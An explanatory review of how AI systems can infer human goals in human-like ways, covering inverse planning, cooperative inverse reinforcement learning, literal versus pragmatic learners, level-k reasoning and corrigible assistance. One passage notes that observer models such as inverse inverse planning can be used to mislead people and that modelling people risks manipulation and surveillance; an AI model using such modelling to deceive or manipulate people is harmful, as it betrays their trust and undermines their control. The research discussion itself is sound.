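# Human-like goal inference and whether it makes AI easier to predict, correct and work with

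## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Goal inference means working out what someone wants from their actions, their words or the corrections they give. People do it all day, mostly without noticing, and computer scientists have tried to build the same ability into machines since the 1970s. The obvious reason is that a machine can help people better if it can infer what they want. A less obvious claim is that a machine that infers goals *the way people do* will be easier for people to anticipate, correct and coordinate with.

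Suppose a man making lunch for friends carries a bowl of salad out of the kitchen and calls back to a household robot, "Can you bring the plates?" There is one table in the dining room and another in the garden, and he hasn't said which he means. He supposes the robot will work out that he means the dining room, because it saw him set off down the hall. This is a prediction about the robot's reasoning, and he makes it in the only way that comes readily, by asking himself what he would think if he saw somebody walking down the hall with a salad. If the robot draws the same conclusion, he can put the bowl down and start pouring drinks. If it doesn't, it takes the plates to the garden or stops to ask, and he has to turn his attention from the lunch to the robot.

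For this claim, goal inference is human-like when it reaches the conclusions a person would reach from the same evidence, including the mistakes people typically make.

### Inverse planning

The best worked-out account of how people read goals comes from Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. Planning runs from a goal to the actions that would achieve it. Inverse planning runs backwards: the observer asks which goal would make the observed actions sensible, and weighs the candidates with Bayes' rule,

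$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}, \text{environment}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal}, \text{environment}) \; P(\text{goal} \mid \text{environment}).$$

The last factor, the prior, is how plausible each goal was before anyone acted. The factor before it, the likelihood, is how probable these actions would be for someone who had that goal, and it contains most of the psychology. Baker and colleagues assume that people expect one another to be roughly efficient, usually taking low-effort routes to their goals. Liu and Spelke (2017) describe this long-standing assumption as a key principle of intuitive psychology, which children use by the age of five when they attribute beliefs and desires to others.

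A common way to write the assumption down makes costlier actions exponentially less likely. In the version that Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, use,

$$P(a \mid g) = \frac{e^{-\beta Q_g(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-\beta Q_g(a')}},$$

where $Q_g(a)$ is the estimated cost of reaching goal $g$ by the best plan that starts with action $a$, and the sum runs over all the actions on offer. The number $\beta$ is a rationality parameter. An observer with a high $\beta$ expects near-perfect efficiency and so reads a lot into every detour. An observer with $\beta$ close to zero expects people to wander, and learns very little from watching them. (Ying and colleagues call $\beta$ a temperature, though it works the other way round from temperature in physics, since turning it up makes behaviour more orderly.)

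Back to the man in the hall. Suppose his path wastes 1 unit of effort if he is heading for the dining room, because he walked round a chair, and 3 units if he is heading for the garden, because the back door was closer. Suppose also that the robot has no prior view either way, and that the sums in the denominator come out the same for both goals, so that they cancel. Then

$$P(\text{dining room}) = \frac{e^{-\beta}}{e^{-\beta} + e^{-3\beta}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2\beta}}.$$

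This gives 0.88 with $\beta = 1$ and 0.55, barely better than chance, with $\beta = 0.1$. Suppose both robots follow the same reasonable policy of going ahead if they are more than 80% sure and asking otherwise. The robot with $\beta = 1$ takes the plates to the dining room, while the robot with $\beta = 0.1$ stops and asks. The second robot would have to see ten such paths to become as confident as the first was after one.

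If the man himself interprets paths with a $\beta$ of about 1, he expects the plates to arrive, and the hesitant robot surprises him. He is surprised because its $\beta$ differs from his, not because it has made a mistake, and its caution might suit a household of people who do wander about. A different prior can cause the same surprise. A robot with $\beta = 1$ that has seen lunch served outdoors four days in five starts with a probability of 0.2 for the dining room, ends at 0.65, and also stops to ask.

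Baker and colleagues used animated mazes to test whether people reason like this. Sixteen people watched a dot, which the instructions described as an intelligent alien, travel past a wall towards one of three marked goals. The animation paused at chosen moments, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes the wall had a gap. If the alien went round the wall instead of through the gap, it was probably not heading for the goal on the direct route through the gap. Viewers drew that conclusion early, before the alien had turned towards any goal.

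An inverse-planning model in which agents occasionally change their minds correlated at 0.97 with the average ratings, but a crude rule (the alien wants whatever it last moved towards) reached 0.96. The two differed on a small group of trials where the latest step was ambiguous and the earlier path was not; people used the earlier path, which the rule ignores. When another sixteen people judged in retrospect what an alien's goal had been partway along, the model correlated at 0.95 and the rule at 0.91. The third experiment is the most telling, and it is the closest to the man's situation because it was about prediction. Twenty-three people saw where an alien had gone before and judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. A model that allowed for stops along the way correlated at 0.96 with their judgements, compared with only 0.54 for an extended version of the crude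 rule.

The parameters matter as much as the correlations, because they changed between experiments. The $\beta$ that best matched people was 2 in the first experiment, 0.5 in the second and 5 in the third. Baker and colleagues suggest that wording may explain part of this, because the second experiment's instructions said that scientists were unsure how the aliens decide where to go, which may have led people to expect erratic aliens. The kind of goal people looked for also shifted, from goals that change to goals with stops on the way. So there is no single human setting for an engineer to copy. A robot with $\beta$ fixed at 2 would be human-like in one maze task and somewhat off in the next. The ratings were also averages over volunteers from one university's subject pool, so they may not describe an individual such as the man in the hall.

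More recent work has extended the model to more complex situations. Ying and colleagues had 206 online players hunt for treasure in a game where they could pay to explore for themselves or pay less to watch another player who knew where things were. A model that inferred the other player's goal, then worked out whether watching longer was worthwhile, correlated at 0.83 with how long people watched. That is about as high as the correlation between one half of the players and the other (0.8), so there was little left to explain. Players tended to watch a step or two longer than the model did. Ying and colleagues suggest they may have been allowing for the chance that the other player's last move was a mistake.

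### From reading people to being read by them

All of this concerns how an observer infers someone's goals from their actions. The claim also requires that inferring people's goals the way people do makes the observer itself easier to understand. The ideas behind that step come from research on teamwork.

In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) extended the psychologist Herbert Clark's account of conversation to relay races, driving in traffic and coaching football teams. They argue that joint work has three requirements. Partners must be able to predict one another, and to redirect one another when things change, which the literature calls directability. They also need common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that they share and know they share. Common ground lets a relay runner say just "stick" and have the next runner put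 a hand back for the baton. The request "Can you bring the plates?" similarly leaves most of its content unsaid.

Partners predict one another partly by consulting their own thinking, according to Klein and colleagues. People assume that others see events as they do and will react as they would. This works reasonably well among people in many settings, although less well than really imagining the situation from the other's position. Klein and colleagues say that people usually can't predict machines this way.

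Their best illustration comes from a flight simulator. A pilot has programmed an approach to one runway, along with limits on the aircraft's altitude at several points during the descent. Air traffic control then switches the aircraft to the parallel runway, and the pilot enters the change. A human colleague would understand that the altitude limits still apply, because the reason for them hasn't changed. The automation deletes them, and the only sign is that two indications vanish from the display. Of eighteen experienced pilots, four never noticed or understood what had happened, and twelve of the other fourteen were too late to keep the aircraft within the limits. The pilots had wrongly expected the machine to interpret the instruction as a colleague would.

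The core argument for human-like goal inference is that if the habit fails because machines don't draw the conclusions people draw, a machine that does draw them might make the habit work again. This goes beyond what Klein and colleagues say, and they would probably resist it. Writing in 2004, they doubted that any automation in sight could be a full partner, and they expected future agents to understand language about as literally as a young child does. Language models already understand it better than that, but the remedies they favoured don't depend on how well machines understand language. They wanted the machine to show its current targets and next actions, and people to be able to set explicit limits on what it may do. A prominent warning that the altitude limits had gone might well have rescued most of those descents without any human-like reasoning by the automation. They also observe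 that people readily hand tasks to simple deterministic devices whose workings are obvious. Human-like inference is therefore one of several ways to make machines predictable, and some of the others are simpler.

Klein and colleagues also warn that making an agent more adaptable can make it less predictable, and that operators may be reluctant to adjust to a system that keeps adjusting to them. The US National Academies' *Machine and Network Elements of Team Decision Making* later repeated the warning. It applies to goal inference, which is a form of adaptation. A robot that answers every request for plates with "Dining room or garden?" is predictable, but it infers nothing. If it instead infers where the man wants the plates, its behavior will depend on his path, the furniture and last week's lunches, and he can predict what it will do only if he has some idea of how it weighs these cues.

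So the claim only makes sense as a comparison, and whether it holds depends on what the robot is compared with. A robot with human-like goal inference seems likely to be easier to predict than one that infers goals in a way foreign to people. It may well be harder to predict than a robot that follows a fixed rule, but preferable because it is more useful.

The habit of consulting one's own thinking has a flaw that making a machine human-like can't fix. People use what they know as a model of what others know, and *The Projective Way of Knowing*, a review article on this habit, argues that they often do so uncritically and end up crediting others with knowledge they don't have. The man with the salad knows where he is going, so his path seems more telling to him than it would to anyone else. If a robot reads the path exactly as a stranger would, it will sometimes disappoint him, as the stranger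 would.

It also matters how people predict behaviour. Psychologists disagree about whether an observer applies a theory of how rational agents behave or simulates the agent by planning as if in its place, and Baker and colleagues say their models fit either account. If prediction is simulation, people may keep assuming that machines plan as they do, and a machine that plans differently will go on surprising them. If prediction rests on a theory, people could learn a separate theory for robots, and a consistent but quite inhuman robot would become easy to predict after some practice.

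### The modern statement

In *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*, Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) make the fullest recent case for building machines around models of human thought. They want AI systems that can serve as "thought partners", and they set three conditions: the machine understands the person, the person understands the machine, and both have a sufficient, shared grasp of the world. The second condition calls for legible behaviour and communication that people can follow intuitively. To meet it, they suggest that engineers look at how humans model other humans.

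One example is CLIPS, a kitchen assistant that adds language to inverse planning. When a cook says, "Can you prepare the vegetables while I knead the dough?", the system considers the joint plans the cook might have in mind. It uses a language model to estimate how probable that sentence would be under each plan, combines the result with what the cook has been doing, and infers that the cook is making pizza. It can then chop vegetables for a pizza, even though the cook didn't say which ones to prepare.

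Collins and colleagues use systems like this one to illustrate a design philosophy. They don't measure whether cooks find such an assistant easier to predict than a rival. They are also careful with the word "human-like", because a machine can be human-centric, meaning that its designers built it around how people think, without presenting itself as a person. They warn that people who treat a machine as human may read intentions into its responses that aren't there. The National Academies chapter gives a practical reason to share that worry. Human performance tends to decline gradually under strain, while automated systems have tended to break down suddenly and often without warning. Somebody who has learned to predict a machine by thinking "what would I do?" may expect it to fail as a person would, and could be badly misled.

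### Three claims and three properties

"Easier to work with" covers at least three different things, and evidence for one of them isn't evidence for the others.

The first is anticipating. Before the robot moves, can the man say what it will do? A researcher can test this by asking him and then watching. Two terms from robotics belong here. Predictability is how well behaviour matches what an observer who knows the goal expects. Legibility is how quickly and confidently an observer who does *not* know the goal can infer it from the behaviour. A robot that takes the shortest way to the dining room may be very predictable to the man, who knows where the plates should go, while a guest in the hall can't tell until the last moment which table it is making for. If it swings early towards the dining-room door, the guest knows sooner, at the price of a slightly odd path. (The mathematics of the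 trade-off comes with the experiments on it.)

A machine that follows a fixed rule can be very easy to anticipate and still be very hard to correct. Suppose the robot picks up the dinner plates and the man says, "No, not those." He probably wants the everyday plates, but he might want the picnic set. The robot is easier to correct if he has to say less before it does what he wants, and that depends on whether it understands what he meant by the correction.

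Coordinating means getting a joint task done while both parties adjust. Success is measured by results, such as how long lunch took and how often the two blocked each other in the doorway. Good mutual prediction helps, but so do conventions, which are settled ways of doing things that each party follows because the other does. Conventions may not depend on goal inference at all. Partners also lose common ground over time. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz note in *Are you with me?* that teammates don't report every change in a task, so their understanding of it diverges and the team does worse. Even partners who reason identically will reach different conclusions when they work from different facts.

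The other distinction is between three properties of the machine: human-like inference, correct inference and an accurate observer model. Suppose the man in the story is going to the garden, but walks through the hall because the back door sticks. Anyone who saw him would guess that he was going to the dining room, and a robot with human-like inference would make the same mistake. A robot that has learned about the door would correctly infer the garden, but its inference wouldn't be human-like. An observer model is a model of how a person watching the machine will interpret what it does. If the robot has an accurate one, it can foresee that the guest in the hall will think it is making a mistake when it carries plates towards the garden. It can then tell the guest about the door.

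These properties affect the man differently. If he realises how his path must look, he expects a misunderstanding and calls out "Garden!" The human-like robot was about to make the error he foresaw. The correct robot was already on its way to the garden, which is more useful and, at least the first time, more surprising. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility that people's models of one another are simpler than the behaviour they describe, just as everyday intuitions about moving objects are simpler than physics. If so, human-like inference and correct inference will differ systematically. In ordinary cases, though, a person's path suggests their real goal and all three robots do the same thing, so an experiment made up only of such cases can't show which property was responsible for the result.

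Collins and colleagues describe two systems that show how far an observer model can be separated from human-like inference. The first, WatChat, answers programmers who ask why their code did something odd. It infers what misunderstanding of the programming language would have led them to expect something else, and builds an explanation that corrects it. WatChat has to represent the misunderstanding accurately, but would be useless if it had the same misunderstanding itself. The second is a storytelling method called inverse inverse planning. It uses a model of how viewers infer a character's goals to arrange a story's events so that they steer those inferences, for instance towards a plot twist. This kind of observer model can make a machine easy to interpret, but it can also be used to mislead. Collins and colleagues list manipulation and surveillance among the risks of modelling people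 at all.

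## Theory of teachers and learners who model each other

The man with the salad wasn't trying to tell the robot anything when he walked down the hall. If he had wanted to show it where he was going, he might have headed for the dining room in an exaggeratedly straight line or stopped for a moment at its door. People often behave like this when they know that somebody is learning from them, and an observer should take that into account when interpreting what they do. A robot that mistakes a deliberate hint for an ordinary walk learns less than it could, while one that makes the opposite mistake becomes too sure of itself. Theorists have worked out in some detail when each mistake happens and what its consequences are.

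### A game in which only one player knows the goal

Most of this work builds on a game that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues defined in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a relative of inverse planning, an algorithm infers an expert's reward function, the numerical score for outcomes that the expert seems to be maximising. The method assumes that the expert pays no attention to the algorithm.

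Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn the algorithm into a second player, a robot. At every step both players see the state of the world $s$ and act, and both receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. The reward depends on the state, the human's action $a^H$, the robot's action $a^R$ and a parameter $\theta$ that stands for what the human wants. Only the human knows $\theta$. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of $\theta$ and revises these probabilities as it watches the human. Later papers call this an assistance game.

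Neither player needs separate instructions to teach or to learn, because the human gets more reward when the robot understands $\theta$. The human can therefore do better overall by choosing a slightly worse action now that shows $\theta$ more clearly. In one example, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

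When $\theta = 0.49$, the human very slightly prefers staples. A human who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each would be worth only 1. A robot that expects this behaviour concludes that $\theta$ is between 0 and 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human had made one of each, the robot would have concluded that $\theta$ was 0.5 and made 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses 0.02 on the human's own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's. A human who prefers staples should make one of each whenever $1 + 50 > (2 + 90)(1-\theta)$, or when $\theta$ is above 41/92, about 0.45. By symmetry, the upper limit is 51/92, about 0.55.

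This proves that acting like an expert is not always the best way to teach, even when the learner expects an expert. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore warn designers to expect experienced users to depart from the learner's assumptions. In a simulated navigation task with 500 random reward functions, robots did better after instructive demonstrations than after expert ones. They did best when they expected the demonstrator to be moderately noisy. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. If it expects perfection, many different goals predict the same path, so the teacher cannot show the robot which one is right.

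Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out a gap in their mathematics. The optimal pair of strategies is the best the human and robot could do if they agreed on a plan before the human learned $\theta$. Real people don't agree on joint plans with their robots, so the robot has to assume something about how the human will behave.

### Hints, and allowing for hints

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) takes its assumption from research on human teaching. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) illustrates that research with a teacher who wants to convey "even numbers" with three examples. The sets 2, 2, 2 and 2, 18, 202 are equally likely to come up at random, but a helpful teacher picks 2, 18, 202 because the other set suggests "the number 2". A learner who knows the teacher is being helpful can conclude more from the examples. The teacher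 can take this into account when choosing examples, the learner can take that into account when interpreting them, and so on.

A literal teacher simply pursues the goal, and a literal learner assumes a literal teacher. A pedagogic teacher chooses actions to reveal the goal, and a pragmatic learner assumes a pedagogic teacher. Fisac and colleagues avoid climbing the ladder forever by looking for a point where the two sides agree. Leaving out the robot's own action to keep the notation short, their two conditions are

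$$\pi_H(a \mid s, b; \theta) \propto e^{\beta Q(s, b, a; \theta)}, \qquad b'(\theta) \propto \pi_H(a \mid s, b; \theta)\, b(\theta).$$

On the left, the human prefers actions with a high $Q$, the total reward the pair can expect afterwards, and $\beta$ sets how reliably she chooses them. On the right, the robot updates its belief from $b$ to $b'$ by Bayes' rule, assuming the human chooses this way. But $Q$ depends on what the robot will believe next, so the two conditions must be solved together. A solution consists of a way for the human to choose actions and a way for the robot to update its beliefs that satisfy both conditions. The human in this model teaches only because a robot that understands her is more useful.

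The test took place in a simulated kitchen, where the cook wants soup but the robot starts out believing that she wants salad. When she waits instead of adding spinach, a literal robot learns little from this and never works out the recipe, whereas a pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach. With four possible recipes and a fairly reliable cook ($\beta = 5$), the pragmatic-pedagogic pair made the right meal 97% of the time and the literal pair 46%. With a very erratic cook ($\beta = 1$), the figures were 29% and 24%.

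No people took part, and each simulated cook behaved just as her robot assumed. The 97% therefore shows how much a pair can gain when both reason about each other, but the experiment did not test a robot that is wrong about its cook. The same limits apply to *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022), in which an artificial pragmatic learner with an artificial pedagogic teacher learned to stack blocks faster, especially from few demonstrations.

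A teacher and learner can also settle on any of several codes. If a robot fetches the red object when the human presses a blue button, and she knows this, she will press blue when she wants red, and the code works. Fisac and colleagues note that people tend to converge on the obvious pairing, but their equations don't determine which pairing is obvious.

### The grass and the pavement

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens when the robot is wrong about the human. In an example small enough to work by hand, a robot knows that it may use the pavement and has to find out whether it may also walk on the grass by watching a person make one trip.

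If the grass is fine, a literal teacher is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement. If it is off limits, she always takes the pavement. Give the two possibilities equal chances beforehand. Seeing her on the grass settles the question. After seeing her on the pavement, a literal learner computes

$$P(\text{grass fine} \mid \text{pavement}) = \frac{1/2}{1/2 + 1} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

Now let the teacher pick each route in proportion to the probability that the literal learner would then give to the truth. If the grass is fine, walking on it would give the truth a probability of 1, and the pavement would give it only 1/3. So she takes the grass three times in four and the pavement once in four. A pragmatic learner who expects this, and sees her on the pavement, computes

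$$P(\text{grass fine} \mid \text{pavement}) = \frac{1/4}{1/4 + 1} = \frac{1}{5}.$$

One more round gives a teacher who takes the pavement one time in six when the grass is fine, and a learner who arrives at 1/7. In general a belief of $1/n$ becomes $1/(n+2)$, so with enough rounds the pavement comes to mean that the grass is forbidden. (Milli and Dragan draw the example with a teacher who has already got there, and who always takes the grass if she may.)

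Each learner's estimate is right if the teacher is the kind it assumes. Suppose a robot goes ahead when it is at least 75% sure and asks otherwise. After one trip on the pavement, the literal learner is 67% sure that the grass is off limits, so it asks. The pragmatic learner is 80% sure, so it goes ahead without asking. If the teacher was pedagogic, 80% is the correct figure and the literal learner's question was probably unnecessary. If she was literal, the pragmatic learner will be wrong one time in three while expecting to be wrong one time in five.

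The error grows with more evidence. After a literal teacher makes three separate trips on the pavement, the true chance that the grass is fine is 1 in 9. The pragmatic learner puts it at 1 in 65, because it assumes she meant each trip to show that the grass is not fine.

### Which mistake costs more

Milli and Dragan prove that the four possible pairings always come in the same order. Write $U(\text{teacher}, \text{learner})$ for the payoff that the two share. The proof assumes that each learner responds as well as possible to the teacher it expects, and that the pedagogic teacher does at least as well with a literal learner as the literal teacher would. It takes three steps:

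1. The pragmatic learner is the best possible learner for a pedagogic teacher, so $U(\text{pedagogic}, \text{pragmatic}) \ge U(\text{pedagogic}, \text{literal})$.
2. The pedagogic teacher improves on the literal teacher when the learner is literal, so $U(\text{pedagogic}, \text{literal}) \ge U(\text{literal}, \text{literal})$.
3. The literal learner is the best possible learner for a literal teacher, so $U(\text{literal}, \text{literal}) \ge U(\text{literal}, \text{pragmatic})$.

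In any task with a shared payoff, a pragmatic learner with a pedagogic teacher does best. Of the two mismatched pairs, a literal learner with a pedagogic teacher ranks second, ahead of even two literal partners, while a pragmatic learner with a literal teacher ranks last.

It is easy to read too much into it, though. A designer chooses the learner and has to take the people as they come. For a designer worried about the worst case, the ranking does settle the matter, since a literal learner never does worse than $U(\text{literal}, \text{literal})$. A designer who cares about the average needs to know how many people are pedagogic. If the share is $q$, the pragmatic learner is better when

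$$q\,[U(\text{ped}, \text{prag}) - U(\text{ped}, \text{lit})] > (1-q)\,[U(\text{lit}, \text{lit}) - U(\text{lit}, \text{prag})],$$

and the ranking doesn't say which bracket is larger. In the grass example, if the payoff is the logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to the truth (a standard way to penalise misplaced confidence), the pragmatic learner wins once more than about 57% of people are pedagogic. Other tasks will have other break-even points.

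### What happened with real teachers

Ho and colleagues had already collected suitable data from sixty people who moved through a grid of coloured tiles towards a goal. Each colour (orange, purple and cyan) could either be safe or deduct two points, which makes eight possible reward functions. One group just did the task. People in the other group were told that somebody else would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that they would earn that person's points as well as their own.

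The people who were showing visited a wider variety of safe colours than those who were just doing, and they revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10. Going back and forth over a safe tile makes no progress, but it shows an observer that the tile is safe. They didn't lose points by doing this. A standard algorithm that assumes an expert demonstrator, which makes it a literal learner, recovered the true reward function better from the showing group, as the second step of the proof would predict.

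In a simpler experiment by Ho and colleagues, people who were showing which of three places was the goal chose routes that ruled out the alternatives more often than people who were just going there. Some of the people showing the goal also swerved on the way to one where the model predicted no difference between showing and doing, so people don't always teach in the way the model describes.

Milli and Dragan gave the coloured-tile paths to a literal and a pragmatic learner and counted how often each guessed the right reward function. As the theory predicts, the pragmatic learner did significantly worse with literal people than the literal learner did with people who were teaching. But the literal learner also did slightly better than the pragmatic one with the people who were teaching, though the difference was not statistically significant. The pragmatic learner should have done much better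 than the literal one with these people, as it did in simulations where the teachers followed the pedagogic model.

Part of the explanation is that not everyone asked to teach was pedagogic in the model's sense. The literal model fit 89.7% of the people who were just doing the task better, while the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those demonstrating it. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% were pedagogic, the pragmatic learner's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal learner's barely changed. They also tried a model in which each person mixes literal and pedagogic moves. The best single mixture was half and half, but individuals tended to be either mostly literal or mostly pedagogic.

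This accounts for a drop of about ten percentage points, which alone would have left the pragmatic learner ahead. People must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody has identified, and the literal learner handled those better too. The result comes from one task and one model of teaching, so a different pragmatic learner might have done better. But this was a leading model in cognitive science, with settings chosen to match these particular people, and most robots will have less information about their teachers.

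### Better prediction, worse inference

When Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic learner a more accurate model of people, the half-and-half mixture, its guesses about the reward function didn't improve, even though the mixture predicted people's moves much better. They then proved that a model can get better at predicting what people do while getting worse at inferring what they want.

Their example has two goals, A and B, three actions and nine observations. People with goal A took action 1 twice and action 2 once. People with goal B took action 2 twice and action 3 four times. Two models give these probabilities for each action:

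| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal A, both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Goal B, first model | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Goal B, second model | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The first model predicts the actions better. It gives the nine observations a probability of $(2/3)^6(1/3)^3$, four times the second model's $(2/3)^4(1/3)^5$. Now turn the models round and infer goals from actions, with equal prior chances for A and B. Actions 1 and 3 give the goal away under either model, so only the three cases of action 2 matter. The first model says 50:50 each time, and gives the true goals a probability of $(1/2)^3 = 0.125$. The second says that action 2 means goal B with probability 2/3, which is right for two cases and wrong for one, so it scores $(1/3)(2/3)^2$, or about 0.148. (The published proof prints the last exponent as 3, which would give 0.099 and reverse the result. With the exponent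 corrected, the proof works.)

The second model is badly wrong about how often people with goal B take action 3, but this error doesn't affect which goal it infers, because action 3 identifies goal B. An engineer who tunes a model of people to predict their behaviour is partly tuning it on cases like this one, where the action already makes the goal clear.

The example also supports only a limited conclusion. The first model matches the observed behaviour exactly and loses only because the learner treats the goals as equally common, when B was twice as common as A. With the correct prior, the first model scores 0.148 and the second 0.128. A more accurate model of people does not hurt a learner that is right about everything else. A robot in somebody's house will usually be wrong about something else, though, and improving its model of people may expose that error.

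### How many levels people use

To build a learner that matches human reasoning, a designer needs to know how many levels deep people reason about each other. Economists measure this with level-$k$ models. A level-0 player follows a simple rule without thinking about anyone else, a level-1 player responds to level-0 players, and so on. According to the survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), Camerer and colleagues fitted such a model to a large body of game data and found an average depth of 1.5. *Experimental Evidence on Iterated Reasoning in Games* reports that levels above 3 are rare in experiments. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (Gill and Rosokha, 2026) classifies a substantial fraction of players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma as level 1 or 2, and finds that cognitive ability and experience predict higher levels.

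These numbers depend a good deal on the task. *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025) cites evidence that people reach level 3 or 4 in a simple number game but sometimes struggle with level 2 when the payoffs are complicated, and that step-by-step training helps. The measurements can also mislead. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) points out that in many standard games a level-2 player makes the same move as a level-0 player, so the move doesn't reveal the player's level. The limits apply to reasoning on the spot. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) finds that in much of a card game, people's responses go beyond what any of five levels of recursion would produce.

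Many of these games give players opposing, or at least separate, interests. In *Reasoning in Reference Games*, Franke and Degen (2016) studied a cooperative task much closer to teaching. A listener sees three figures, including a robot in a red hat and a green monster in a red hat, and receives the message "red hat". The speaker could have sent "green monster" but had no message for "robot". A listener who reasons that the speaker would have used "green monster" for the monster picks the robot. Listeners solved such problems 77% of the time. They solved harder problems, which require another step of reasoning, 57% of the time, not far above chance.

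Franke and Degen then estimated each person's depth separately. About 12% of speakers were literal, 84% were at level 1 and 4% at level 2. About 30% of listeners were literal, 56% were at level 1 and 14% at level 2. A model that put every speaker at level 1 and every listener at level 2 still correlated at 0.997 with the averaged choices, so a theory can fit averages closely even when it fits few of the individuals.

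The listener figures matter for choosing between the literal and pragmatic learners. A level-1 listener assumes the speaker picks any true message at random, as the literal learner does in the grass example. Only a level-2 listener assumes, as the pragmatic learner does, that the speaker was trying to be informative, and only about one listener in seven did that. In *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021) similarly concluded that speakers were informative but listeners rarely made use of it. The recursive model predicted listeners no better than a model based on literal meaning and prior expectations.

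A pragmatic learner may be less human-like than a literal one. However, the evidence comes from one-off online games between strangers who could send only a handful of permitted messages. People who live together may well read more into each other's choices. People also seem to adjust to their partner. *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* compares how people interpret children and adults. A machine that reasons about its partner to a fixed depth, even a well-chosen one, could not adjust in this way.

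### Being able to put the robot right

A learner should leave people some control as well as be accurate. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) reply to Milli and Dragan that a pragmatic robot leaves people more control because it responds more to what they do, even if its model of them is imperfect.

In one example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes. Two blocks are in place, one on top of the other, and each partner will add one more. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. As in the grass problem, one action identifies the goal and the other doesn't: a block on top shows that the goal is the tall shape, but a block at the side fits both shapes. If the robot first gives the wide shape a probability of $b$ and the person places a block at the side,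 a literal robot's belief in the wide shape rises only to $2b/(1+b)$, however rational it takes the person to be. This is still less than one half if $b$ is below 1/3.

A person who wants the wide shape then has no way to get it by placing blocks. Whether she puts her block at the side or on top, the robot puts its own in the other position, which produces the tall shape.

A pedagogic person who wanted the tall shape would start on top, because that signal is clearer. A pragmatic robot that expects this can treat a block at the side as a request for the wide shape, whatever it believed before. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning is enough to reach the best possible result if each goal has its own signal, signalling carries no penalty, and both partners are close to perfectly rational. They tested this reasoning in simulation, without human participants.

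The claim about control holds only for people who know how the robot interprets their actions. Suppose one person in five wants the wide shape, the robot's initial belief matches this, and everybody is literal. A literal robot builds the wrong shape for that fifth. A pragmatic robot builds the right shape for them, but it fails the half of tall-shape users who started at the side, who are 40% of everyone. The pragmatic robot fails twice as often in this example, although a user who has learned how it works can always get the shape she wants.

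Other recent work has made assistance games more practical but has not settled what to assume about people. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scales these games from about ten possible reward settings to roughly $10^{400}$. The assistant learns the best response to a fixed model of the human, so any fault in that model carries over to the assistant.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) instead studies two partners who learn to coordinate over many rounds. The human's goal can change each round, and the assistant sees only the human's action and the resulting reward. The paper's algorithms eventually earn at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. The guarantee depends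 on the human following a prescribed algorithm, which few people will do, and changing strategy rarely while the assistant adapts quickly. The assistant doesn't have to reason like a person.

### When to match people's reasoning

A pragmatic learner makes sense when people know that the machine is learning from them and have had time to discover how it responds. The case is strongest when they can't make themselves understood to a literal learner, as in the block problem. A surgeon who trains with the same robotic assistant for a year might fit that description. A visitor giving directions to a delivery robot probably doesn't, and there the literal learner looks like the safer default. It learns somewhat more slowly from people who teach, but it still benefits from their teaching and doesn't mistake other people's habits for messages. Milli and Dragan suggest that effort might be better spent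 on making robots easy to teach than on designing them to assume that people are teaching.

A literal learner can still make human-like inferences, since many human listeners seem to reason in much the same way. The theory gives reason not to add levels of recursion in the hope that a deeper learner will automatically be closer to people. How deeply people reason varies with the individual, the task and the amount of practice, and a machine that reasons more deeply than its partner can do worse than a literal learner.

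## Measurements of how closely machine inferences match people's

Researchers usually show people and a model the same behaviour, get probabilities for each possible goal from both, and correlate the two sets. A correlation of 1 means that the model's probabilities rise and fall exactly in step with people's, and 0 means that they show no such relationship. Researchers almost always average people's answers across everyone who watched. The calculation doesn't include the true goal, so a model can score well by making the same mistakes as people, as the definition of human-like goal inference requires.

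### Plans that fail

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models people who start acting before they have thought their plan through. Early inverse-planning models describe such people poorly because they treat everyone as a good planner who occasionally takes a wrong step. The test world is a maze with coloured gems, locked doors and keys that work only once. In one sequence, an agent that wants the blue gem uses its first key on a door that brings it closer, when it should have collected the two keys at the bottom of the maze. It can no longer reach the gem, but anyone watching can tell which gem it wanted.

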